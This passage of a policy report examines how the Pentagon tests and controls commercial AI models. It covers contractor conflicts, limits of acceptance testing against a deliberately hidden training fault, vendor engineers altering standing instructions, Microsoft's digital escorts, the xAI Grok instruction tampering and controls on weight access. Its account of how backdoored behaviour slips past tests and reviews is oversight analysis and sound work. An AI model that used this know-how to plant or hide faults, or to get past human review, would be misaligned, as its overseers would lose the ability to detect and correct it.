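Scale AI shows how easily these roles overlap. It made Defense Llama, it labels data for other companies' models, and in February 2024 it announced that the CDAO had hired it to build a framework for testing large language models. The Pentagon may have handled each overlap properly, and few firms know as much about testing. But if a Scale test ranked Defense Llama above a rival's model, an official would have to consider whether the test favored Scale's own product.

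For major weapons programs, Congress generally bars employees of the company that makes the system from taking part in its operational test, the trial under realistic conditions before full production. That ban probably does not cover an office chatbot that the Pentagon obtains through a prototype agreement, because the chatbot is not likely to count as a major weapons program. The agreement is also outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the regulation's conflict rules apply only if officials write similar terms into it. Even without such terms, an official could hardly hand the final decision to a vendor, because the principle behind Subpart 7.5, that contractors may not perform inherently governmental functions, is older and broader than the regulation.

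### What remains when a contractor writes the report

A contractor might choose 3,000 test prompts, grade the answers, propose 90 percent as the pass mark and report a score of 94. An official then reads the report's two-page summary and signs. The official has legally made the decision, but could judge only whether to trust the contractor, because every fact that might have supported a refusal came through the contractor.

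The Pentagon's case against Anthropic included a contractor's report, though it covered the company rather than a model. The "Due Diligence Preliminary Report" was dated February 26, 2026, two days after Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the supply chain label. It was the only record supporting the label that predated his announcement. Judge Lin found that it did not provide evidence of the risks that officials later cited. The officials reached their decision on other grounds, so the report did not act as a real check on that decision.

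An official who wants a real choice can get one with fairly little effort by writing some of the test questions, keeping them from the contractor until the day of the test, and reading the raw answers. Reading forty answers takes an hour or two. Forty is far too few to estimate an error rate, but an experienced intelligence officer would spot a model that is confidently wrong about things every junior analyst knows. The official should also ask to see the worst answers from the contractor's own test, because an average score of 94 percent doesn't show whether the failures are clumsy sentences or hospitals on a target list.

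Contractors have a good argument for being involved in testing. Few officials can build a sound test for a language model, and the Pentagon competes for people who can with companies that pay far more. A competent contractor will test a model better than officials who don't know how. But relying on contractors becomes a problem when nobody in the government knows enough to question their results.

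### Thirty days to field a new model

In the January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War told the CDAO to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so the deadline affects who wins contracts as well as how fast officials work. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, calls it an "express directive".

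ChatGPT Mil launched 203 days after OpenAI's announcement, but it was a new product, so that doesn't show that officials missed the target. The next version will be a fairer test, since the hosting and much of the paperwork will already be in place.

Approving new versions quickly has benefits. If the model in service gets 8 percent of questions wrong and a new one gets 5 percent wrong, each month of delay causes three avoidable errors for every hundred questions. Newer models may also resist attacks that work on older ones. Hegseth went further in his memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend. That may be true of a tool that drafts travel memos. Applying it to every military use, however, means deciding before testing what testers are supposed to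 determine for each version.

Thirty days is enough time to run a decent test but not to fix much. If graders need five minutes for each of 3,000 answers, the grading takes 250 hours, or about a week for six people. Developers replace a model rather than patch it, so if testers find a serious fault on day 20, the official must refuse the version, accept the fault or miss the target. Developers could ease the problem by giving testers the model some weeks before its public release, since the 30 days start only at release.

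The memorandum also lists testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the possible "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, run by Michael's office, that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The CDAO, which measures how quickly projects deploy, has also reported to Michael since August 2025. Michael therefore oversees both the people who want a model in service and the people who can set aside a testing rule, roles that an accounts office would keep separate when approving a purchase.

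Hegseth still expects the models to be truthful. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes his definition of responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities", employed securely and lawfully. He also told the CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. Officials can only find out whether a model is truthful by testing it, and he listed testing among the blockers.

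### Fewer people to do the testing

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both Congress and the secretary. The Pentagon called the eliminated functions redundant and said the change would save more than $300 million a year.

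The office concentrates on major weapons programs, so the cuts may not have removed anyone who would have tested a chatbot. But it had published a manual on testing AI-enabled systems only the previous December, and its staff had no stake in a quick launch. Rebuilding that expertise takes years. Contractors are the obvious substitute in the meantime, but using them brings back the conflicts of interest.

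Several senior leaders and technical specialists left the CDAO during 2025, and the office had at least three heads between January 2025 and January 2026. The Pentagon has not said publicly how many of the office's remaining staff test models. Those testers now have three developers' models to examine on GenAI.mil, along with the models on classified networks, and a new version of any of them can arrive at any time.

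### What Congress requires

Michael's board cannot waive a statute, so the annual defense authorization acts are the firmest protection that testing has. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1533 tells the secretary to set up a cross-functional team to write one assessment framework for all the department's models. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, the deadlines are:

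- June 1, 2026, for setting up the team
- January 1, 2027, for choosing the offices that will lead on particular uses of AI
- June 1, 2027, for the framework
- January 1, 2028, for assessing every major AI system

The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, periods for validating models, and requirements for documenting how a model was developed. The documentation could matter most, because it is the only item on the list that might give officials information about training. Congress did not say how detailed the documents must be, and developers will resist handing over much about their data.

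Congress gave the job of writing the test to a team made up mainly of people who want models in use. The CDAO leads the team, and its members include technology officers, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the officials who buy equipment for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The operational test office is not a listed member, although the secretary may add it. The team's stated purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement" of models.

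A system counts as major only if at least 500 people use it in a year and a failure would have serious effects. GenAI.mil easily meets the first condition, but a targeting tool used by 300 analysts would not, so it could go without the required assessment however dangerous its mistakes. The timetable is also slow for this technology, since a developer that releases a model every three months will have released about eight between the act's passage and the assessment deadline. The section does not expressly require a new assessment for each one.

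According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the act also requires a security policy on AI within 180 days and a report to Congress by August 31, 2026. Lawfare notes that the intelligence agencies must set their own testing standards, based on the risk of each use. For some models, Congress made the decision itself rather than leaving it to testers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Pentagon may not use AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, without a waiver for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

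The act for fiscal year 2027 could put the 30-day target into law. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets out a framework, proposed by a House subcommittee in May 2026, for deploying models within 30 days of their public availability. The framework includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, and a registry of each model's version history, performance and security status. It must also comply with existing testing rules. The registry is the most useful part for controlling changes, because an inspector could use it to find out which version a unit was using when something went wrong.

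The subcommittee also wanted new rules for AI that influences decisions about using force, including procedures for when a model or its data changes materially. The wording refers to "rapidly fielding" the changed system, though the bill's summary also mentions validating it again. Another section would create a program for reporting AI incidents, which could bring users' complaints to people who can act on them.

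The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The subcommittee's proposals may change or be dropped before a final act passes.

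### How much a test can catch

There is a good case for acceptance testing as a second check on the developer for ordinary faults. Someone outside the company tests the model and can reject it, and in a sealed deployment they test the same files that soldiers will use. A version that refuses to read classified papers or does badly at Arabic is unlikely to pass. Developers also have reason to find such faults first, because a rejection would be embarrassing and expensive.

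Rare faults are harder to catch. A model that makes a serious error on a fraction p of questions has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n test questions without one. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a serious error. A perfect score on 3,000 questions therefore cannot confidently rule out an error rate just under one in a thousand. If half a million people each ask five questions a day, that rate would produce about 2,500 serious errors daily. To rule out a rate ten times lower, testers need ten times as many questions.

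This calculation assumes that test questions resemble the ones soldiers will ask. It does not help against someone who has hidden a fault on purpose. The imaginary engineer who taught a model to understate troop numbers at one port can pick a port that the testers are unlikely to mention. If the test questions cover 400 of the 40,000 places that the military might ask about, and the engineer picks at random, the testers have a 1 percent chance of asking about the right one. An engineer who has seen the Pentagon's sample tasks can pick a port that is even less likely to come up. Even if a question did mention the port, the grader would probably treat one wrong number in a long test as an ordinary error.

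The government's lawyers seem to doubt that testing would stop a determined developer from changing its model. In a March 2026 filing, they warned that Anthropic might alter its model "before" or during an operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. That warning would matter little if the Pentagon trusted its tests to reveal such a change.

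An acceptance test therefore adds an organization that can refuse an obvious change, but almost nobody who would stop a well-hidden one.

Testing also provides less protection when the developer keeps running the model, because Pentagon testers examine whatever version the service gives them that day. If the developer replaces the model a month later, the testers may not have the files needed to compare the two versions. OpenAI and the Pentagon have not published any rule on who must approve such a replacement under their classified agreement.

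Officials could test the service every week with the same few hundred secret questions, sent from an ordinary user's account so that the vendor cannot tell the test from normal work. Language models vary their wording, so the testers would have to compare scores rather than exact answers. A sudden change in the score or the number of refusals would be a reason to call the vendor. The test would catch a careless replacement or a tightened or loosened filter, but it would still miss the port.

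## Vendor engineers working inside military systems

Before a model that has passed the Pentagon's tests is of much use to an intelligence analyst, someone has to connect it to the analyst's reports and maps, write its standing instructions and decide who may use it. Forward-deployed engineers, who are vendor employees working inside the customer's organization and systems, do much of this work.

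Palantir describes the job in an advertisement on the recruiting site Clera. A few engineers and some non-technical colleagues serve one customer and work out which Palantir products it needs. Some teams install the software for units far from a data center, on equipment as small as a single server blade, a slim computer that slides into a rack. Palantir asks these recruits for "high independence", which makes sense when nobody else can fix a fault, but the engineer may then be the only person on site who understands the system.

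### One question about a bridge

Suppose an analyst asks a military assistant built on a language model whether trucks can cross a certain bridge. The engineers who set up the assistant can affect the answer in several ways without changing the model's weights.

Vendor engineers write the model's standing instructions, and even a prudent-sounding instruction can make the model omit something important. If it is told to report only what two sources confirm, it will leave out a bridge collapse that only one patrol saw.

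Vendor engineers also decide which documents the model reads. The software searches the unit's reports and passes the ones that best match the question to the model. If 12 reports mention a bridge, the software sends five, and a patrol's report that the bridge is closed ranks sixth, the model will probably answer that the bridge is open. Raising the limit from five to ten could reverse the answer.

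The engineers may give the model tools, which are other programs it can run. If the only tool looks up maps, a wrong answer misleads one analyst, who may catch the mistake. If a tool files transport orders, the same mistake can send a convoy to a broken bridge.

The software should check that a user has permission to open a report before it passes the report to the model. An engineer in a hurry can instead connect the model through one account with access to every report, and the model may then quote a secret report to someone without the clearance for it.

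When the assistant gives bad answers, the engineers look for the cause in the logs, which normally record the questions, documents and answers. So an integrator's engineer may read requests that Anthropic could not see in Claude Gov.

Some of these changes can do as much as retraining. An engineer could get much the same result as the 50 relabeled patrol reports in the earlier example by adding one sentence to the assistant's instructions that tells it to treat reports from that border crossing as routine. The sentence takes effect at once and needs no special computers. It is also far easier to find than altered weights, because anyone who reads it will understand it. But instructions cannot teach a model a language it never learned, and they don't reliably overcome refusals that the developer trained into it.

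The last column of the table is an inference from the approval steps and from how quickly units make changes, because the Pentagon has not published a rule that sorts the changes this way.

| Change | Effect compared with retraining | Release approval |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The same, since this is how retraining reaches users | Yes, with tests of the answers |
| Standing instructions | Can match fine-tuning on a narrow subject | Probably not, after the first version |
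| Documents and search settings | Often greater on questions of fact | Security of the connection, rarely the answers |
| New tools | Turns wrong answers into wrong actions | Probably a security review |
| User permissions | Changes who gets an answer more than what it is | A security review, if someone asks for one |
| Fault repair | Anything from none to all of the above | Depends on what the engineer changes |

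Emil Michael told reporters in September that all the Palantir work on the Maven Smart System had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, Vincent reports. Instructions tuned for one model can work differently in another, so every application on the platform needed to be checked again. Only the integrator's engineers and the units' own technical staff were well placed to do this.

### Building an app in a day

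US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo around the world for the military. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, its leaders seated data scientists and engineers in its operations center, next to the officers running the operation. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, according to Vincent's (2026) interview with Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Samuelson wanted a working version of each app within 24 hours. All of them ran in Maven, and the command still uses some.

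One app read State Department cables and picked out those that might affect the command's flights and bases. Staff who relied on it would not know about a cable it had left out. Another app let the commander, Gen. Randall Reed, ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours on that summary, and because they read the underlying data every day, they might have noticed something wrong in it.

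These engineers came from the command's own analysis center, so government staff can do forward-deployed work if they have the skills, at least on a vendor's platform. An app needed by the next morning cannot have gone through the months of security testing that Tucker described for ChatGPT Mil. The command presumably relied on the approval that Maven already had.

The Army wants to make quick changes normal. Under a "continuous authority to operate", an official approves the process for making and monitoring changes, and engineers can then release new versions without getting a signature for each one. In April 2026 Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the service was close to getting the Pentagon's full approval for an Army-wide policy, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). A continuous authority may be safer than a thorough review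 every few years, because automated scans can run on every release. But the scans look for flaws in code, so they would not flag the instruction about two sources, which is an ordinary English sentence.

The engineer who builds an app may also write its quality checks. The job site Talanto lists a job for a senior forward-deployed engineer on Army Vantage, a data platform that runs on Palantir's software. The engineer would build the dashboards, set the automated quality checks for each release, and configure the logs and alerts. Many software teams work this way, and colleagues may review the results. Without that review, one person decides what the system does, what counts as a fault and what the logs record.

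Soldiers are learning to do some of the vendor engineers' work themselves. In April 2026 the U.S. Army ran a five-day online competition in which 42 teams built AI workflows on Vantage, with real-time help from Palantir's engineers. One of Palantir's tools for the event was called "AI Forward Deployed Engineers", which suggests that software may soon take over part of the engineers' job. Soldiers who can build a workflow are more likely to notice a fault in a vendor's.

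### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had been helping to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Pentagon rules allow only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle the sensitive data on those systems. Microsoft has much of its technical staff abroad, so for nearly a decade it had used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who did the typing:

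1. An engineer in China files a request to do a job, such as updating a firewall.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the request and meets the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly describes the job and sends the commands.
4. The escort pastes them into the Pentagon's system.

The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. ProPublica investigated ordinary cloud maintenance, not language models, and did not establish that any engineer had done harm. But someone who can run commands on a cloud server may be able to replace the files of a model on that server.

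The escorts could end a session if they suspected something, but many would not have recognized harmful activity. A contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a secret clearance but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred". "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if someone ran a harmful script named "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". He thought the damage would be limited and that escorts were mainly useful for providing "a recording and a witness".

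Insight Global's escorts, about 50 in all, together handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. Even 900 requests would average only 18 per escort, though the escorts presumably served engineers in other countries too. Lack of time was therefore probably not the main problem, and an escort who understood the commands could have read them all.

Microsoft pointed to other safeguards, including automated code reviews, audit logs and a system called Lockbox, in which a US employee reviews each request. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort system, called the remaining risk minimal. The safeguards might well have stopped a clumsy attack, but it is hard to judge whether they would have stopped a skilled one because Microsoft would not explain how Lockbox works. Nearly everyone who could have objected to a command worked for Microsoft or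 its contractors.

The government barely monitored the arrangement. Microsoft said it had disclosed it, but ProPublica later obtained a security plan that did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said he probably should have known about the escorts. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, warned a Pentagon hotline and several lawmakers about the arrangement. Investigators at the Defense Information Systems Agency interviewed him under oath, then closed the case and referred it to the agency's management. Nobody acted on his warning publicly for another year.

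Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials about the plan, said Pentagon staff had raised the idea of hiring US citizens to do the maintenance directly. Microsoft thought that would be too expensive, and escorts became "the path of least resistance".

After the story became public, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Hegseth asking which contractors used Chinese personnel, ProPublica reported. Microsoft said the same month that it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon systems. Hegseth rebuked the company in a video in August, and the Pentagon opened an investigation.

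In September 2025 the Pentagon changed its security rules for cloud companies. According to ProPublica, the rules still allow escorts, but with these conditions:

- Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the systems.
- Escorts must be "technically qualified" in the technology to which they give access.
- Logs must identify the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country, the commands and the changed settings.

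These changes are sensible, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already recommended technically qualified escorts for maintenance on government premises, and officials approved Microsoft's cloud anyway. The new rule will work only if someone tests the escorts' skills. The logs will help only if someone outside the vendor reads them, and ProPublica does not report any requirement for outside review.

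### The Army's battlefield network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, is meant to combine radio traffic, maps, drones and planning software in one view for commanders. In July 2025 the Army gave the defense company Anduril a $100 million prototype agreement. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists Palantir, Microsoft and four smaller firms as partners. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

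Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, was much less impressed. In a memorandum dated September 5, 2025, he wrote that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", and that the Army could not verify the software's security either. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story, gives his main findings:

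- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the person's clearance.
- No log recorded what users did.
- The system ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone detecting it. The same gaps would have hidden a dishonest vendor employee. Chiulli also described what looked like "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Pomerleau quoted this line in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the Breaking Defense article that broke the story.

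Anduril replied that the memorandum was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said no one had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. That may be true, since the code flaws in the reported findings were in other companies' applications, but it hardly addresses the missing logs and access controls. Garciga, who was Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army find and reduce the risks. According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, officials said the fixes allowed an exercise on September 15 to go ahead "without delay".

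The exercise began ten days after the memorandum. In that time engineers could have turned on logging, restricted users' access and removed the worst applications. They could hardly have worked through more than 600 possible flaws in three programs, although many of these may have been harmless code flagged by automated scanners. The public evidence for the early fixes consists of statements by the officials and companies responsible for them.

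Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes an exercise the following summer at Fort Irwin, California, with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors on the network. Joe Welch, the Army official overseeing the modernization, said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the network. During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. The account comes from officers speaking to invited reporters, but if it is accurate, the Army can now detect and stop problems that it could not a year earlier.

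GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) notes that Army testers, reporting on an exercise in January and February, listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities as work for future events. Vendors also change the software while soldiers use it, making what the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* calls "in-stride improvements" during exercises. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of fiscal year 2032, which would make a careless update far more dangerous than it was in a prototype.

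Chiulli, a government official, did his job well. He understood the system and described its problems in a memorandum before the Army expanded it. However, he did not have the user logs, and the exercise went ahead on schedule.

### OpenAI's staff on classified networks

Under OpenAI's February 2026 agreement, the company keeps its own safety filters and its employees have a role in classified work. OpenAI says cleared forward-deployed engineers will be "helping the government", with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

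The engineers' job is presumably to make the model useful to military staff, but the researchers' job is less clear. OpenAI presents its staff as "additional assurance" that nobody will use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and says the researchers will help improve the systems over time. In the trade-press account *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW*, Smith (2026) describes both groups as helping to ensure compliance with the agreed safeguards, which would mean that they check the Pentagon's use of the model for OpenAI. OpenAI has not described any official who checks, for the Pentagon, the changes its staff make.

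"In the loop" often means that a person must approve each step before it happens, but even moderately heavy use would rule that out here. A researcher who reads one request a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so OpenAI would need about 208 full-time researchers to read 100,000 requests a day. If a filter flagged about a thousand of those, two researchers could read them. The researchers therefore probably see flagged requests, samples or disputed cases, and may never see a request that the filter misses.

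They also depend on the government they are watching, which grants their clearances and decides which programs they may see, so officials could keep a researcher away from a sensitive project. A researcher who finds a violation can tell colleagues with the right clearance, and OpenAI could then block such requests or end the contract, but telling the public could be a crime. The contract excerpt OpenAI published has no terms about its staff's access or powers, though the unpublished parts may.

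Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to companies having this role. She told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". An OpenAI researcher has no special authority to decide whether a search of phone records is lawful. But removing the researchers would leave the decision to the people who want the search, which is worse unless someone else is checking the requests. Letting a Pentagon lawyer from outside the unit see the same flagged requests would answer Khlaaf's objection and give the researchers someone to report concerns to.

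The 2025 agreements gave developers a similar double role, in which they were to help the Pentagon forecast the risks of AI models, including their own. According to The Intercept, the contracts credit the companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", a claim Khlaaf doubted. The companies probably know their models best, so officials should want their forecasts. But they also have a reason to describe a risk as one their next product will solve.

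### Technology executives as Army officers

Some people hold positions on both sides. On June 13, 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, a rank that Task & Purpose, a military news site, called unusually high for a direct commission. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
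- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's chief research officer

Officers the Army recruited from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir serve part-time as senior advisers in a unit called Detachment 201. The Army presents the program as a way to serve without leaving a career. It gets advice it could not easily hire, but the advice comes from companies that sell to it. DefenseScoop's *Army recruits officers from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir* reports that Palantir supplies Maven and the Army's TITAN vehicle, and that Meta had just announced a partnership with Anduril on headsets for soldiers.

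The Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement three days after Weil's commission. Officials must have negotiated it well before then, and there is no sign that his commission affected it. Federal law bars officers from taking part in government matters that affect their own finances. That rule works fairly well for a single contract award but less well for general advice, such as how fast the Army should adopt new models, which could benefit Palantir or OpenAI without mentioning either.

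The four are advisers, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they can change or approve a model. But a vendor's executive serving in uniform should not count as a separate government check on that vendor.

### When an escort is a real check

The three arrangements had different weaknesses.

| Who was watching | Skill | Record of the work | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's escorts, until 2025 | Often too little | The live session and audit logs | Could end a session |
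| The Army's authorizing official, September 2025 | Enough to find the faults | No user logs | Could object, but the exercise went ahead |
| OpenAI's cleared researchers | Strong on the model, weaker on military matters | Not public | Not public; OpenAI runs the filters |

The skill a checker needs depends on the change. Only a trained engineer can tell whether a script really repairs a server, but an intelligence officer who has never written code can judge an instruction to ignore reports with a single source, probably better than the engineer who wrote it. Having such an officer sign every change to the standing instructions would take little effort, and it would provide a check on one of the most powerful changes a vendor's engineer can make.

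Technical skill is harder to find. According to *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026), the Pentagon is recruiting young technologists for two-year terms in what it calls the "War Force", promising them "policymaking and national-scale impact". These recruits could make good co-signers, but many will leave around the time they come to know the systems well, and some will presumably go to the vendors.

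A checker also needs records that the vendor's engineer cannot edit. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor many of its AI systems, because the systems are proprietary. Immediately copying each log entry to a computer that only the government administers would solve part of the problem. An engineer could still choose what the system logs, so the government should help decide that too.

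Reviewing changes need not slow a war much. If a skilled reviewer had spent three hours on each of Transportation Command's 33 apps, the work would have taken 99 hours, or about seven hours a day for two weeks. Daily revisions would add to that, and one reviewer might not be enough. But the command could have concentrated on the apps whose actions can't be undone. An app that files transport orders should wait for the reviewer's approval, while one that summarizes cables can go into use during the review, because staff can return to the old method if the reviewer finds a fault.

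The reviewer must be able to refuse to sign, even when a general wants the app by morning. That is difficult for someone whose next promotion depends on the general, and even harder for a contractor's employee earning $18 an hour.

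## Checks on staff inside the developer

In May 2025, xAI admitted that someone had got around its controls and changed the standing instructions of the Grok bot that replies to users on X, Elon Musk's social network. After the change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, the bot began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute.

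xAI explained the incident the next day in a post that VentureBeat reproduced. An "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review. xAI promised to:

- publish Grok's standing instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could comment on changes;
- add checks so that employees could not alter the instructions without a review;
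- set up a team, on duty day and night, to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss.

The company named nobody, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not disclose what happened to the staff involved. In February 2025, the company had blamed an earlier change on a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder. Two such episodes in three months suggest that the review had been easy to avoid for some time. VentureBeat also quoted a reply in which Grok blamed "some rogue employee", but that reply is not useful evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible answer without any information about the company's investigation.

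The CDAO's award to xAI came two months after the change. The incident involved the public product, and Grok did not join the Pentagon's portal until August 2026, so the incident is weak evidence about the controls on the military version. It does show that someone can get around a developer's review rule. Users noticed within hours because the replies were absurd and anyone on X could read them. A soldier's exchange with a chatbot is private, and a change that affected only questions about one port would give nobody a reason to complain.

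### How someone gets around a review

In a normal code review, an engineer proposes a change, a colleague reads and approves it, and software then installs it on the computers that serve users. xAI's word "circumvented" could describe at least three failures. The engineer may have edited the instructions directly on the live system, the engineer may have had enough permissions to approve the change alone, or a colleague may have approved it without reading it.

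The first two failures call for software that blocks any installation a second person hasn't approved. Somebody has to administer that software, though, and most companies keep an emergency override for faults that can't wait for a reviewer. A second person should be alerted whenever anyone uses the override. Software is little help with the third failure, for which the company needs reviewers with enough time to read and a manager willing to wait for them.

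The new controls were tested on July 8, 2025, six days before the Pentagon's award, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI later blamed an update to code that ran before the bot answered, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. Nobody had to act secretly to cause this failure. Publishing the bot's instructions did help outsiders this time, since they could read a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But the published file did not include the code that xAI blamed, and 16 hours was a slow response for a team that works around the clock.

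### What the developers have published about access to weights

The rule most relevant to a military customer is two-person approval, under which nobody can access a model's weights until a second person agrees. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for models that might help someone make biological weapons, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. Others included stricter change management and limits on the software that staff computers can run. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, needed approval from more than one person.

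The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined a series of security levels. At one level, staff outside the core research team could no longer access a model's raw weights on their own. Later versions referred instead to a scale developed by RAND, a research institute. xAI's May 2025 promise concerned its model's instructions and did not mention weights. The companies may have changed these rules since.

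These rules mainly protect against theft. A two-person rule on copying the weights will stop an engineer from walking out with them, but the people who train a model still have to be able to change it. Anthropic's policy also had a gap. About a week before announcing the stricter safeguards, the company amended the policy so that the safeguards did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already had access to the systems that process the weights, or could ask for it. The amendment was candid and probably realistic, because no company has an easy defense against its own experts, but those experts are the people a general would worry about most.

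| Control | Who has described it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Review of changes to standing instructions | xAI, for its public bot | The published text, but not whether the company uses the same review for the military version |
| A second person's approval before anyone gets the weights | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing, without the access records |
| Restricted access to raw weights | Google DeepMind | The wording of the policy |
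| A team watching for bad answers | xAI | How long the public bot takes to recover from a fault |
| Vetting of staff | The government, for people with clearances | The Pentagon can consult its own clearance files; the public can't |

A "cleared vendor" may have staff without clearances. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic as a company, and individual employees need clearances to handle secrets. But engineers who prepare general training data or tune the commercial model may never see a classified document, and so may not need a clearance, even though a military version starts from their work.

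California has made some of these promises easier to enforce. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. It also prohibits materially false statements about compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Outsiders still can't see whether a second engineer approved a particular change. But a company that ignores its published rules now takes a legal risk, although a penalty of that size is small for a developer with a $200 million Pentagon agreement.

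### Checking a training run

Someone who wants to corrupt a model during training can change the data, the code or the configuration, which is a file of settings such as how many times to repeat each set of examples. For instance, an engineer could change the settings so that the software repeats a group of 50 misleading examples already in the data forty times. A reviewer who read the examples but not the settings would approve the run.

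A developer can check its own staff by keeping a signed record of the data, code and configuration that produced each set of weights. The software should write the record automatically and store it where the training team can't edit it. If a fault appears six months later, investigators can at least find out who approved what.

A second team could also repeat the training. Given the same starting weights, file and settings, it could probably rerun the job in the earlier example, with 10,000 patrol reports and 1,500 training steps, in a few hours. The two sets of weights might not match exactly, because chips that add numbers in a different order round them slightly differently, so the teams would have to compare the models' answers to a few thousand questions instead of their digital fingerprints. A large difference would suggest that somebody had switched the file or the settings after the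 review. The comparison would not reveal a bad label in the approved file, because it would affect both models.

Nobody is likely to repeat the original training in this way, because it would cost too much. A customer therefore has to rely on the developer's records of that stage and on the people who keep them.

### AI agents working with an engineer's permissions

Developers now give some engineering work to AI agents, which can edit code, start training runs and read the results. An agent often works through an engineer's account, with the engineer's permissions, so the log may show the engineer's name on a change the engineer never read.

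AI agents make a two-person rule harder to keep. If an engineer directs ten agents that each propose 12 changes a day, a colleague who spends ten minutes on each change needs 20 hours to review one day's work. Another agent could do the reviewing, and it may well catch more ordinary bugs than a tired person. But it wouldn't satisfy the rule, because the engineer would still be the only person involved. The agents may also share blind spots if they run on the same model, and the engineer may be in charge of both.

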